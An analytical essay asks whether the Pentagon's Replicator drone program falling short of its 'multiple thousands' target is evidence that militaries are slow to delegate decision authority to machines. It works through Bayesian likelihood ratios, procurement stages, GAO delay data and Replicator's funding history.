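# Whether procurement shortfalls are evidence against upward creep of military autonomy

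## What deliveries, autonomy and decision authority are

In August 2023 the US Department of Defense announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. By then it had reportedly fielded only hundreds. The gap could mean that armed forces are slow to hand decisions to machines, or only that the Pentagon is slow to buy equipment.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, led Replicator. The first round sought "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough that commanders accept losing some in use. The figure of "hundreds" comes from one former official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). A second program, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is to supply uncrewed jets that fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. The service aims to have 500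 of the first aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). It has designated two models, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury.

### Scale, autonomy and decision authority

Scale is the number of systems in service. A missed delivery target is a fact about scale, and drawing any conclusion from it about machine decisions requires a further argument.

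Autonomy is what a system can technically do without human input at each step. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described it as a spectrum that runs from a simple autopilot, through automatic take-off and landing and then swarms that follow rules, to AI models running on the vehicle or remotely. CSET expected most Replicator systems to have simpler autonomy, because training AI for combat is complex and costly and the Pentagon wanted many cheap vehicles quickly.

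Decision authority is the set of decisions, above all on the use of force, that a system is permitted to make or carry out without a further human decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates recommending an action from executing it, because permission to act directly removes a chance for someone to review the action first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Pentagon Directive 3000.09 similarly categorizes weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and only secondarily, if at all, by technical sophistication.

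A machine can have a good deal of autonomy but very little authority. One example, described in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), is Fortem's DroneHunter, a drone that intercepts other drones. Many of its users insist on a human operator, so it falls just short of the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Without that requirement, the same aircraft would come very close to meeting the definition. Sometimes the software sets the limit instead. An unnamed engineer who worked on the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, told an author at CEPA, a policy institute, that its programming does not let it attack without human supervision. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates that onboard target recognition does not by itself give a weapon permission to fire.

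Permission can also change during a mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an injured soldier to safety. The commander orders it to put concealment ahead of speed, to report back if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle chooses its own route within those constraints. If the commander had set the detour threshold at 20%, the vehicle would have had more authority without any new hardware or code.

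Now take a force that planned to field 3,000 drones and fielded 300. The rules are the same in either case: each drone may attack only a target that a human has selected. The smaller force has a tenth of the scale and exactly the same authority per system. Suppose next that the commander of the 300 lets each drone choose its own target inside a marked area, and that each flies one attack a day. The number of targets that machines select per day is the number of drones multiplied by the number of selections each may make alone:

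- 3,000 drones under the old rule: 3,000 × 0 = 0
- 300 drones under the new rule: 300 × 1 = 300

The force that missed its procurement target by 90% is now the one in which machines choose what to attack. A procurement shortfall lowers the first factor in the multiplication, the number of drones delivered. Whether it is also evidence about the second factor depends on why the drones were not delivered.

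The two factors are not wholly independent, although the example obscures this by holding the rules fixed. Large numbers strain human supervision. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike by a single first-person-view drone. At that ratio, 3,000 drones in the air at once would need 9,000 to 18,000 people, and 300 would need 900 to 1,800. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues similarly that organizations may delegate tactical or even operational decisions in cyber operations to software agents simply because there are too many agents to manage one by one. A shortfall could therefore ease one pressure to delegate, even if the formal rules stay the same.

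Formal rules are also an imperfect measure of who decides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that approval offers limited protection when it becomes routine, and that a reviewer needs enough information, competence and time, and must be able to refuse in practice. An operator who has a few seconds to confirm a target proposed by software has formal authority over the decision. It is harder to tell how much of that authority the operator exercises, and delivery counts don't measure it.

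### Levels of war and upward creep

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether a drone should strike a particular truck. Operational decisions concern a campaign, such as which bridges and depots to hit this week and in what order. Strategic decisions concern war and escalation, such as whether to answer the loss of a ship by bombing bases on the enemy's mainland.

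An armed force can set software's permissions separately at each level. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, proposes different permissions for three levels. In tactical use, the software may issue immediate alerts and suggestions, but humans directly control any action that affects weapon systems. In operational use, it may correlate information and propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. In strategic use, it produces analyses and scenarios, and generals and the defense ministry decide. This is a proposed design, and a conservative one, since the software only advises at every level.

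Upward creep is the gradual spread of decision authority from tactical tasks to operational ones and then to strategic ones. If the Pentagon had delivered every Replicator drone on time and let each choose its own targets, the drones would have gained only tactical authority, which is not upward creep. Authority over campaigns would more likely pass to planning software, which is already in use. The Modern War Journal (2026), from West Point, describes uncrewed systems at the tactical edge and decision-support tools that inform operational and strategic planning. People decide whether to accept what these tools propose. Upward creep would occur if people stopped making those decisions, formally or in practice.

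How far this has gone is disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a gradual erosion of human decision-making, in which the pressure to match the speed and scale of AI-driven warfare leads commanders to rely on AI for broader tactical decisions as well as for individual weapons. This mechanism is plausible, but it stays within the tactical level and concerns how much commanders rely on AI more than what AI is permitted to decide. In an article on command and control, James Johnson argues that confining AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its effects at the strategic level. If he is right, machine decisions can have strategic consequences even when machines have only tactical authority, and a rule that limits them to that level offers less safety than it seems to.

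Most concern about rising military autonomy stems from the fear of escalation at machine speed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version in which states program "red lines" directly into their drone fleets, sometimes to look tough in negotiations. When one side crosses a line, the other side's automated response crosses a deeper one, and the exchange continues. This requires machines with standing permission to decide when to escalate, which is a much higher level of authority than control over a single engagement. A fleet of any size that may strike only targets an operator has picked cannot escalate this way.

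The number of drones still affects the risk of accidental clashes, because systems have to meet before they can provoke each other. Two opposing fleets of 3,000 drones allow nine million possible pairings, and two fleets of 300 allow 90,000. Most pairings would never happen, so these figures are only a crude upper limit, but a shortfall of that size on both sides would lower the limit a hundredfold. Someone worried about accidental clashes therefore has some reason to welcome late deliveries, whatever they indicate about decision authority.

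Some analysts think the focus on weapons is misplaced. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that fully autonomous weapons are an old concern and that the urgent one is the integration of modern AI into a wider set of operational contexts. On that view, counting drones is the wrong way to look for creep in either direction.

### From requirement to fielding

A promised system passes through several stages before a unit can use it. Someone states a requirement, Congress and the Pentagon find money, an office signs a contract, a factory builds and delivers the system, testers and commanders clear it, and a unit trains with it. The gap between prototype and service, where projects stall, is usually called the "valley of death." *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of Replicator by Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who launched it, and Sherman, her speechwriter,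 describes several such valleys, one at each of the main hand-offs.

Procurement starts with requirements. Hicks and Sherman report that validating a need and selecting systems to meet it normally takes one to two years because one office waits for another; the Replicator team ran the steps in parallel. A requirement can also shrink before anyone signs a contract. The Navy once planned a carrier-based drone for surveillance and strike, then downgraded it into what became the MQ-25 refueling tanker. Many observers blamed cultural resistance, although Hicks and Sherman allow that the change may have been wise. The downgrade would not appear as a missed delivery of strike drones, because the Navy was no longer promising any. Reluctance to trust machines with force can therefore reduce a requirement without causing a delivery shortfall.

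Funding is the next obstacle. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, it funds the government through continuing resolutions, which largely hold each budget line at its existing amount. By Hicks and Sherman's count, the Pentagon spent a total of nearly five years under such resolutions between 2011 and Replicator's launch. A new effort that starts between budgets has to use money that Congress approved for something else.

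A system on contract has been ordered. It is delivered when the maker hands it over, perhaps to a depot, and fielded only when a unit able to use it has it. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's first round, said the team had helped supply hundreds of drones and suggested there were "thousands more on contract". Officials who count orders and critics who count fielded systems can both be correct while giving very different totals for the same program.

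Factories then have to produce the systems. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study based partly on interviews, cites a builder of uncrewed ships who is waiting for motor electronics that only two or three suppliers in the world make. Such a delay has a supply cause, meaning one that lies in money, contracting, components or manufacturing.

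Problems with autonomy are most likely to cause a shortfall during testing and approval, when autonomous functions may fail, people may not trust them, or officials may be unable to approve them. A hold-up at this stage may have nothing to do with autonomy, though. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Steckler attributes the interval to development and to operational and safety assessments. The dates alone don't show whether the autonomy was at fault.

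A system delivered to a unit may still go unused. A defense official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, one warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. Army units that had received the RQ-7 Shadow drone to fly alongside Apache helicopters began leaving it behind when they deployed. The Shadow would still count as fielded in any tally, even though its operators had concluded that it was not worth taking.

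### The two readings

On the slow-handover reading, a shortfall is a sign that decision authority is spreading slowly. No prominent author appears to argue this explicitly, so the argument here is a reconstruction. Commanders cannot delegate to machines they do not have, and seldom delegate to ones they have not used. Granting a machine authority would also require the confidence of the institutions that delay its purchase, including test offices, cautious officers and units without doctrine for the new equipment. An organization that takes years to accept a drone will probably take longer to let it choose targets.

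Steckler comes closest to treating procurement shortfalls as evidence against upward creep. He uses Replicator as a leading case of slow adoption, lists eight kinds of barrier, from immature technology to human oversight, and finds it hard to foresee military leaders soon losing their authority to approve the use of force. He also concedes that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones and that a much larger and faster war could change his forecast, and both points weaken any general inference. Other skeptics make supporting claims, but these are about the technology and don't rest on delivery figures. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's journal, observes that small drones and emerging autonomous weapons still depend on human oversight, and The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow's autonomy* rejects the belief that AI-driven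 swarms are "just a procurement decision away".

The slow-handover reading shares a premise with some early alarm about Replicator. Within months of the program's launch, Bajak (2023) linked it to machine authority in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Anyone who thought thousands of drones would hasten decisions about that authority has some reason to think hundreds would hasten them less.

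The separate-causes reading holds that budgets, factories and contracting offices determine how many systems arrive, while policy, software and commanders' orders determine what each may do. Bondar and Mande provide the strongest material for it. "Buying drones is the easy part," they write, and they place lethal decision-making in the software that assigns targets and directs the force, whichever drones it controls. If authority lies there, a software change could alter what every connected drone may do, whether there are 300 or 3,000 of them. Bondar and Mande do not apply this argument to Replicator's shortfall, so that step is also a reconstruction. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full end-to-end autonomy, which is largely consistent with the skeptics' view of present technology.

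In an essay reported by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan fault Replicator for buying hardware without working out how autonomous formations would fight. A skeptic can infer that units will be slow to trust such equipment. Someone who argues for separate causes can reply that the number of drones and the way commanders use them were always different problems and needed different solutions.

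Settling the disagreement requires knowing why the 2,700 drones in the earlier example are missing. If a motor supplier had a two-year backlog, their absence is almost no evidence about how much authority the other 300 will get. It is stronger evidence if testers held them back because the target recognition kept failing.

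## When a missed delivery target counts as evidence

A shortfall in drone deliveries is evidence that machines are gaining authority slowly rather than quickly only if the shortfall is more likely when they are gaining it slowly. If it is equally likely either way, it is not evidence on the question, however large it is. A motor backlog, for example, would delay drones under any policy on machine decisions. Failing target recognition is different because it gives a military a reason not to delegate decisions to machines.

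### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. S stands for "slow", F for "fast" and E for the observation, so P(E | S) is the probability of E if S is true.

likelihood ratio = P(E | S) / P(E | F)

A ratio above 1 favors slow growth, a ratio below 1 favors fast growth, and a ratio of exactly 1 favors neither.

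The ratio determines how far a belief should move. Where the belief ends up also depends on where it started, and the odds form of Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(S | E) / P(F | E) = [P(S) / P(F)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | F)]

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. If S and F are the only options, odds of 3 to 1 in favor of S mean that S has a 75% probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows that the rule holds for any two rival hypotheses, even when other possibilities exist. For example, authority could be growing fast in planning software and slowly in drones. The percentages below exclude such mixtures by assuming that either S or F is true.

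### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities. The example starts with 50% for each hypothesis and assumes that any shortfall has a single cause, either supply or autonomy. If authority is growing fast, a program has a 0.60 chance of a shortfall caused by supply and a 0.10 chance of one caused by autonomy. If authority is growing slowly, the chances are 0.60 and 0.30. Otherwise, the program delivers on target.

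| What an observer learns | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Likelihood ratio | "Slow" afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, cause unknown | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Shortfall, autonomy cause | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Shortfall, supply cause | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 50% |
| No shortfall | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 25% |

For the unknown cause, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.29. The starting odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are 1.29 to 1, a probability of about 56%.

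The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the likelihood ratio to the quality of a medical test, where it equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. A doctor would learn very little from a positive result on a test that flags 90% of sick people and 70% of healthy people, and a shortfall of unknown cause is similarly weak evidence.

In this example, the cause of the shortfall matters considerably more than the shortfall itself. Learning only that the program missed its target moves the estimate by six points, to 56%. That figure is an average of the 50% for a supply cause and the 75% for an autonomy cause, weighted three to one toward supply because a shortfall is three times as likely to have a supply cause. An investigator who became 90% confident that the cause was supply would lower the estimate to about 53%, while one who became 90% confident that it was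 autonomy would raise it to about 73%.

### Changing the inputs

Someone who initially gives slow growth a 20% probability would raise it to 24% after a shortfall of unknown cause, and to 43% after one known to be caused by a failure of autonomy. Two people who agree on every likelihood in the table can therefore still disagree about which hypothesis is more probable after learning that autonomy failed, if they started with different probabilities.

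The assumption that supply causes have the same probability, 0.60, under fast and slow growth matters more than the starting point. It is why a known supply cause leaves the estimate at 50%. But perhaps a military that is keen on machine authority also funds its drones better and has fewer supply problems. If the probability under fast growth is 0.45 instead, a known supply cause raises "slow" to 57% and an unknown cause raises it to 62%. Alternatively, a keen military might order more drones than its factories can build. If supply causes have a probability of 0.70 under fast growth and 0.50 under slow growth, the total probability of a shortfall is 0.80 either way. A shortfall of unknown cause is then no evidence, and a known supply cause lowers "slow" to 42%. The second possibility seems at least as plausible for a rushed program like Replicator, which is a reason to distrust any confident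 reading of a supply delay, including that it is exactly neutral.

The threefold ratio for autonomy causes could also be too high. A force pushing hard to delegate will attempt harder functions and may have more failures as a result. If the probabilities were 0.15 under fast growth and 0.20 under slow growth, a known autonomy cause would raise the probability of "slow" to only 57%. The ratio should shrink further when the question is upward creep. A drone that cannot recognize a tank is decent evidence that commanders will not soon let that drone pick its own targets. It is much weaker evidence about whether a headquarters will let planning software decide which depots to strike over a month, because that software doesn't depend on the drone's camera.

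Several shortfalls can be stronger evidence than one. If five independent programs all fell short for unknown reasons, each shortfall would multiply the odds of "slow" by 1.29, and together they would raise its probability from 50% to about 78%. But if the same budget freeze delayed all five, the observer has learned one fact about Congress and should count it only once.

### How often defense programs run late

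A shortfall is also weaker evidence when most programs run late anyway. In the worked example, supply problems stop 60% of programs. Autonomy problems stop a quarter of the rest if authority is growing fast and three quarters if it is growing slowly. If only the rate of supply problems changed, a shortfall of unknown cause would raise the probability of slow growth to 75% with no supply problems, 67% at a rate of 20%, and 51% at a rate of 90%, which is barely a change. Delivery on target would lower that probability to 25% in every case, but it would happen less often as supply problems became more common.

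The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, publishes the main figures on the Pentagon's delivery record. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's costliest programs now take an average of just over 12 years from start to first usable capability. The 43 programs that have reached that point took an average of 11 years, and 17 that have not are expected to average 12 years and 5 months. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, gives the same 12-year average.

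A CSIS study of acquisition speed distinguishes cycle time, which is how long a program takes, from cycle time growth, which is how far it overruns its first estimate. Only cycle time growth resembles a missed delivery target. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) treats the 12 years as lateness, but a program that takes 12 years is on time if that was the plan.

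GAO's direct evidence on lateness comes from a closer look at 32 programs. Over the past year, two of them formally postponed their first usable capability by roughly a year or more. Another eight kept that date but postponed events it depends on, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production. Six have not set a new date. GAO considers the unchanged dates overly optimistic and expects further delays, so a count of formal postponements understates how late these programs are running. In the 2024 edition, more than half of the programs GAO assessed reported delays within the previous year, according to Naval Technology. An older GAO review, summarized in HSToday's *DOD's Drive to Deliver Capabilities Faster Increases Importance of Program Knowledge*, found an average delay of more than two years.

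Many of the late programs have nothing to do with machine decisions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports destroyers running 55 months behind because of workforce problems, supply chains and design changes. The Navy's uncrewed MQ-25 tanker is two and a half years late to its initial capability, according to Army Times. That delay looks ordinary next to the destroyers' and gives little reason to blame the lack of an onboard pilot, but two programs are far too few to show whether uncrewed systems run later than crewed ones.

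Outright failure is common too. In GAO's 2026 assessment, three programs reported that they had ended or were about to end: the Army's M-10 Booker armored vehicle, a Navy frigate cut from 20 ships to two, and a control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion. GAO attributes all three endings to long delays caused by development problems. A service's culture can also lead it to end a program, as may have happened with the Navy's planned strike drone.

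The comparison with Replicator is imperfect because GAO's averages cover huge programs that often develop new technology over a decade, while Replicator was meant to buy small systems that were nearly ready. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway, which allows programs about five years for rapid prototyping and fielding, is a closer match. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that entered it had immature technologies, and GAO found programs leaving it without anything a unit could use. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technology, reached full production within five years.

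Hicks and Sherman cite another success, the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan by the thousands. That program used proven designs and had a nearly unlimited budget. Delay is therefore not inevitable, and it would be more surprising in a small program with mature technology and secure funding than the averages for large programs suggest. Such a delay would still not point specifically to autonomy, because immature technology can mean an engine, a radio or a sensor. Even a technical delay is due to autonomy only if the functions that failed were autonomous.

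### What the launch and the shortfall each count for

Replicator's launch alarmed some people for reasons that make its shortfall relevant. Bajak reported for the Associated Press in November 2023 that the program was expected to accelerate "hard decisions" about which AI was mature and trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Experts told him that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, and Bajak added that this was especially true if militaries deployed lethal weapons in large swarms. On this account, the number of weapons deployed is one of the factors that increases machines' authority. The Arms Control Association's headline, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, goes further and describes the launch as a plan to field autonomous weapons.

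Anyone who reasoned this way would have counted on-time delivery as evidence for fast growth, so they must count a failure to deliver as evidence against it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the example of the wartime suspicion of a Japanese-American Fifth Column, a hidden network of saboteurs. People who took the absence of sabotage as a sign of the Fifth Column would have had to take sabotage as a sign against it, which is absurd.

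The two movements need not be the same size. In the worked example, delivery on target would raise "fast" from 50% to 75%, while a shortfall of unknown cause lowers it only to about 44%. The sizes differ because delivery had a 20% chance and a shortfall had an 80% chance. Multiplying each movement by its probability gives 5 points up (20% of 25) and 5 points down (80% of 6.25), so the expected movements cancel. They must cancel, because anyone who expected their estimate to move in a particular direction on average should already have changed it. Pruss (2016) makes the same general point in *Absence of evidence is evidence of absence*: the absence of evidence does count against a hypothesis, but it may count very little.

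The launch was a separate observation two years earlier, and it still counts after the shortfall. Suppose someone in 2023 thought a program like Replicator was twice as probable if authority was growing fast. The launch would have raised their probability of fast growth from 50% to 67%. With the same likelihoods as before, a shortfall of unknown cause would lower it to 61%. If the cause was known to be autonomy, the probability would fall to 40%, below where it began, and if the cause was known to be supply, it would stay at 67%. Staying at 67% makes sense if the launch was alarming because it revealed what Pentagon leaders wanted, since a shortage of motors doesn't change that. If the worry was that thousands of drones would overwhelm their human supervisors, even a shortage of motors is some reassurance until the motors arrive.

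Likewise, skeptics cannot cite late delivery as a sign of restraint if they would have dismissed on-time delivery as a purchasing success with no bearing on machine authority.

Both sides also had little information about how much authority the weapons would have. Bajak could not find out whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, and a spokeswoman would not say. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the Pentagon did not reply to 14 organizations that asked whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force. If every Replicator drone would attack only targets that an operator chose, delivering all of them on time would have been much weaker evidence of fast growth than the example assumes, and the shortfall would be correspondingly weaker evidence against it.

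### Why a promised number is a poor baseline

A shortfall is the difference between what a program promised and what it delivered, so a larger promise increases the shortfall without changing anything in the field. A program that delivers 300 drones has missed its target by 90% if it promised 3,000 and by 25% if it promised 400. Either way, the 300 drones are an increase over the number in service before the program began.

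Replicator's target was partly a tool for changing the Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman recount that the idea first circulated as a "Trojan Horse", a single near-term project that would bring broader reform with it. They describe the announcement as a "moonshot", with the goal and deadline public before anyone had selected the systems. They think easy goals may be met but seldom change much. Hicks spoke in similar terms at the time. In a September 2023 speech, according to the Department of Defense, she called the target "a big goal" and added that the replication "isn't just about production". In a January 2024 interview, published as a16z's *Collaborative Disruption at the DoD with Kathleen Hicks and Sharon Weinberger* (2024), she called the goal "audacious" and said the real benefit would be transforming the Pentagon's system.

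A leader who sets a target for this purpose accepts a higher risk of missing it, and that risk exists whether authority is growing fast or slowly. If a shortfall had a probability of 0.95 under slow growth and 0.90 under fast growth, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, and the probability of slow growth would rise only from 50% to 51%. Officials can call any missed target a stretch goal afterward, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that Replicator's proponents now point to its effect on procurement as the more important success. But Hicks was describing the wider purpose long before the deadline.

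Hicks and Sherman also maintain that the target was realistic. Their team checked beforehand whether suitable systems were mature enough and whether the money could be found, and concluded that thousands of systems in two years was achievable. If they were right, the shortfall was less likely at the outset and its cause is more worth knowing. They acknowledge that others thought the target unrealistic. Anyone who held that view in 2023 had little reason to be surprised in 2025, or to revise any belief about machine authority. But someone who trusted Hicks's assurance in August 2024, reported by the Department of Defense, that the program was on track would need to find out what went wrong in the final year.

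## What Replicator promised and delivered, and the supply problems behind the gap

The Pentagon classifies both the number of drones Replicator was supposed to field and the number it did field. Some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they did not know the target. The only public figures are a goal of "multiple thousands" and later remarks about "hundreds". These indicate that the program probably missed its deadline, but not by how much.

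### The goal, the systems and the money

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced the goal of having multiple thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in multiple domains (settings in which forces operate, such as the air, land, the sea surface or underwater). By Hicks and Sherman's account, Hicks approved one batch of systems in December 2023, and units received the first deliveries in May 2024. She approved another batch that summer, and the Pentagon announced part of it in November, nine months before the deadline.

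Officials have named only a few of Replicator's systems. The Congressional Research Service lists four aircraft that officials have confirmed. The Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600 are loitering munitions, which fly over an area and then dive into a target. The Ghost-X and the C-100 are small drones that the Army uses for surveillance. Anduril's Dive-LD, an undersea vehicle, is reportedly also part of the program, and officials have mentioned surface vessels without identifying them. Seven companies supply software for autonomy and for command and control.

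The planned cost was about $1 billion, split roughly evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Hicks's team expected to find the first $500 million in existing budget lines or by "reprogramming", which means moving money from the purpose Congress approved to another one. Reprogramming above a certain amount requires Congress's consent. The Congressional Research Service records a request to reprogram $300 million from fiscal 2023, a $200 million appropriation for fiscal 2024 and a $500 million request for fiscal 2025.

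The $300 million and the $200 million may overlap. Hicks and Sherman recount that Senate appropriators canceled funding in the underspent accounts the Pentagon had offered for reprogramming and put the money into the 2024 defense bill themselves, because the usual review by four committees would have been slow. They add that the public figure of "more than $200,000,000" was lower than the real total.

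### Where "hundreds" comes from

The figure of "hundreds" comes from a former official, though many accounts credit it to the Congressional Research Service, which only repeated it. The sentence in the Service's January 2026 text also appears in its September 2025 edition, so the later date doesn't indicate a newer count. The January text refers to a panel discussion on August 21, 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). T.S. Allen, the former Replicator director, was one of the speakers.

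Allen said that the team had delivered hundreds of drones "as of the time that I left", which was June 2025, according to Hicks and Sherman. The best public figure is therefore from about two months before the program's deadline. Factories were still producing drones under Replicator contracts when Allen left, and nobody has published a total for the end of August.

Other reports confirm less than they seem to. The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people and concluded that the program had apparently fielded only hundreds of systems, but it cites the Congressional Research Service for the number. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* mentions several current and former officials who suggested a figure in the hundreds, but Allen is the only one it names alongside a number. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop any figures.

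The shortfall is probably real. Several people had the knowledge and the motive to announce that Replicator had met its deadline, but none has done so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 only that the program had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of systems. The public wording is too vague to show how large the shortfall was. It fits a goal of 2,000 systems with 900 fielded, which is 55% short, and also a goal of 5,000 with 200 fielded, which is 96% short.

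### Whether Replicator succeeded

The verdict depends on which stage of procurement counts.

| What an observer counts | What is public | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on contract | Hundreds delivered and "thousands more on contract" by June 2025 | Yes |
| Systems delivered | Hundreds by June 2025, with more on the way | Not by June; probably not by August |
| Systems fielded with units able to use them | Examples, but no total | Probably not |
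| Systems delivered or fielded since the deadline | No total | Possibly, but late |

Allen counts the result as a win and "sort of mission accomplished", partly because, as he told the Brookings audience, the team sent the drones to operating forces and not just to "some exercise in Indiana". He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when taking over and who, about a year later, considered the ones from Replicator among the brigade's most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen expects people to remember Replicator most for helping the Navy start an uncrewed fleet. He also concedes that land forces probably need about ten times what the program delivered.

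Hicks and Sherman are more cautious about the count. They maintain that Replicator was on track when they left office on January 20, 2025, but say they know too little to explain what happened afterward or to judge whether industry delivered enough by August. They think the program may have reached its goal since then. They cite the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive", as evidence that it survived. They also estimate that a July 2025 spending law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had selected.

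The claim that Replicator was "on track" is hard to test. The Pentagon had announced the second batch only two months before Hicks left, so the plan must have relied on a surge of deliveries in its last months. The program could have been on schedule when she left even if that surge never came. The new money is good evidence that Congress liked the idea, but it doesn't show that the drones arrived on time.

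Critics doubted from the start that the Pentagon could meet Replicator's timelines. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances. His argument was about buying rules and budgets, not machine decisions. An industry source later told The Washington Times that Silicon Valley firms were good at marketing but that "deliverables have been lacking". Others in the same article disagreed, citing more than 100 examples of Defense Innovation Unit technology that the services now field at scale.

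Hicks's goal was to field systems by a set date, so systems that were only ordered don't count toward it. By that standard, Replicator very likely failed. Allen's stronger argument is that it took many units from having no modern drones to having some, which matters more to a brigade commander than the total number of drones.

### Late budgets

Replicator began a month before fiscal 2024, and its planners assumed that Congress would soon pass a budget close to what its committees had already approved. Congress did not pass the budget until March 2024, six months late and almost seven months into the 24-month program. The Pentagon budgeted directly for Replicator for the first time in fiscal 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget for that year and kept the department on a continuing resolution throughout. Hicks and Sherman credit a $500 million line in the spending law that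 President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, with making up the missing funds.

In April 2025 Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million, half the planned total, with four months left. Aditi Kumar, formerly the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command, suggested at Brookings that an American drone still cost around $150,000 to $200,000 when it ought to cost $10,000 to $50,000. At the higher prices, $500 million would buy 2,500 to 3,300 drones if all of it went to drones, but Replicator also spent money on software, boats and testing. Smaller drones cost less, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that Replicator needed the second year's money on time to deliver "multiple thousands".

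Kumar did not regard money as the main constraint. She said the team believed the Pentagon already had enough and was failing to spend some of it. The Defense Innovation Unit also received $983 million for fiscal 2024, and could use part of it for either development or production. This money would have reduced the effect of the late budgets but not eliminated it, because the military services were doing most of the buying and their budget lines were frozen.

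A late budget is almost no evidence about decision authority, since a continuing resolution holds back money for both trucks and drones. The July 2025 budget line had the stated purpose of "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities", which suggests that Congress did not withhold the money out of unease about autonomy.

### Limits on starting programs mid-year

In July 2023, a month before the launch, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to Pentagon requests for more freedom to start programs between budgets. It argued that blanket permission would undermine Congress's constitutional control of spending. Hicks's team concluded that Replicator could not be a new program with new funding. The services would have to run it through existing programs, and Congress would have to approve any large transfer.

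Funding transfers also met opposition in Congress. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who chaired a hearing on Replicator, warned the Pentagon against taking money from long-range anti-ship missiles, and Hicks had to promise that the department would not.

The committee's objection and Gallagher's are little evidence of how much authority anyone wanted drones to have. The committee's complaint covered new programs of every kind, and the committee noted that Congress approves most mid-year requests and that the Pentagon had not fully used the authority it already had. Gallagher was worried about missiles, which were competing with the drones for money. Still, legislators who disliked autonomous weapons could have raised a procedural objection to slow them down, so such an objection doesn't prove indifference to the weapons themselves.

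### A thin industrial base and Chinese parts

The American industry for cheap drones was small in 2023. Hicks and Sherman blame this partly on DJI, a Chinese company that dominated the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. Kumar recalled that when Replicator chose the Switchblade, a weapon already in use in Ukraine, its maker was still producing it "in the single digits". By November 2024 the Pentagon had made awards to more than 30 hardware and software companies, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors.

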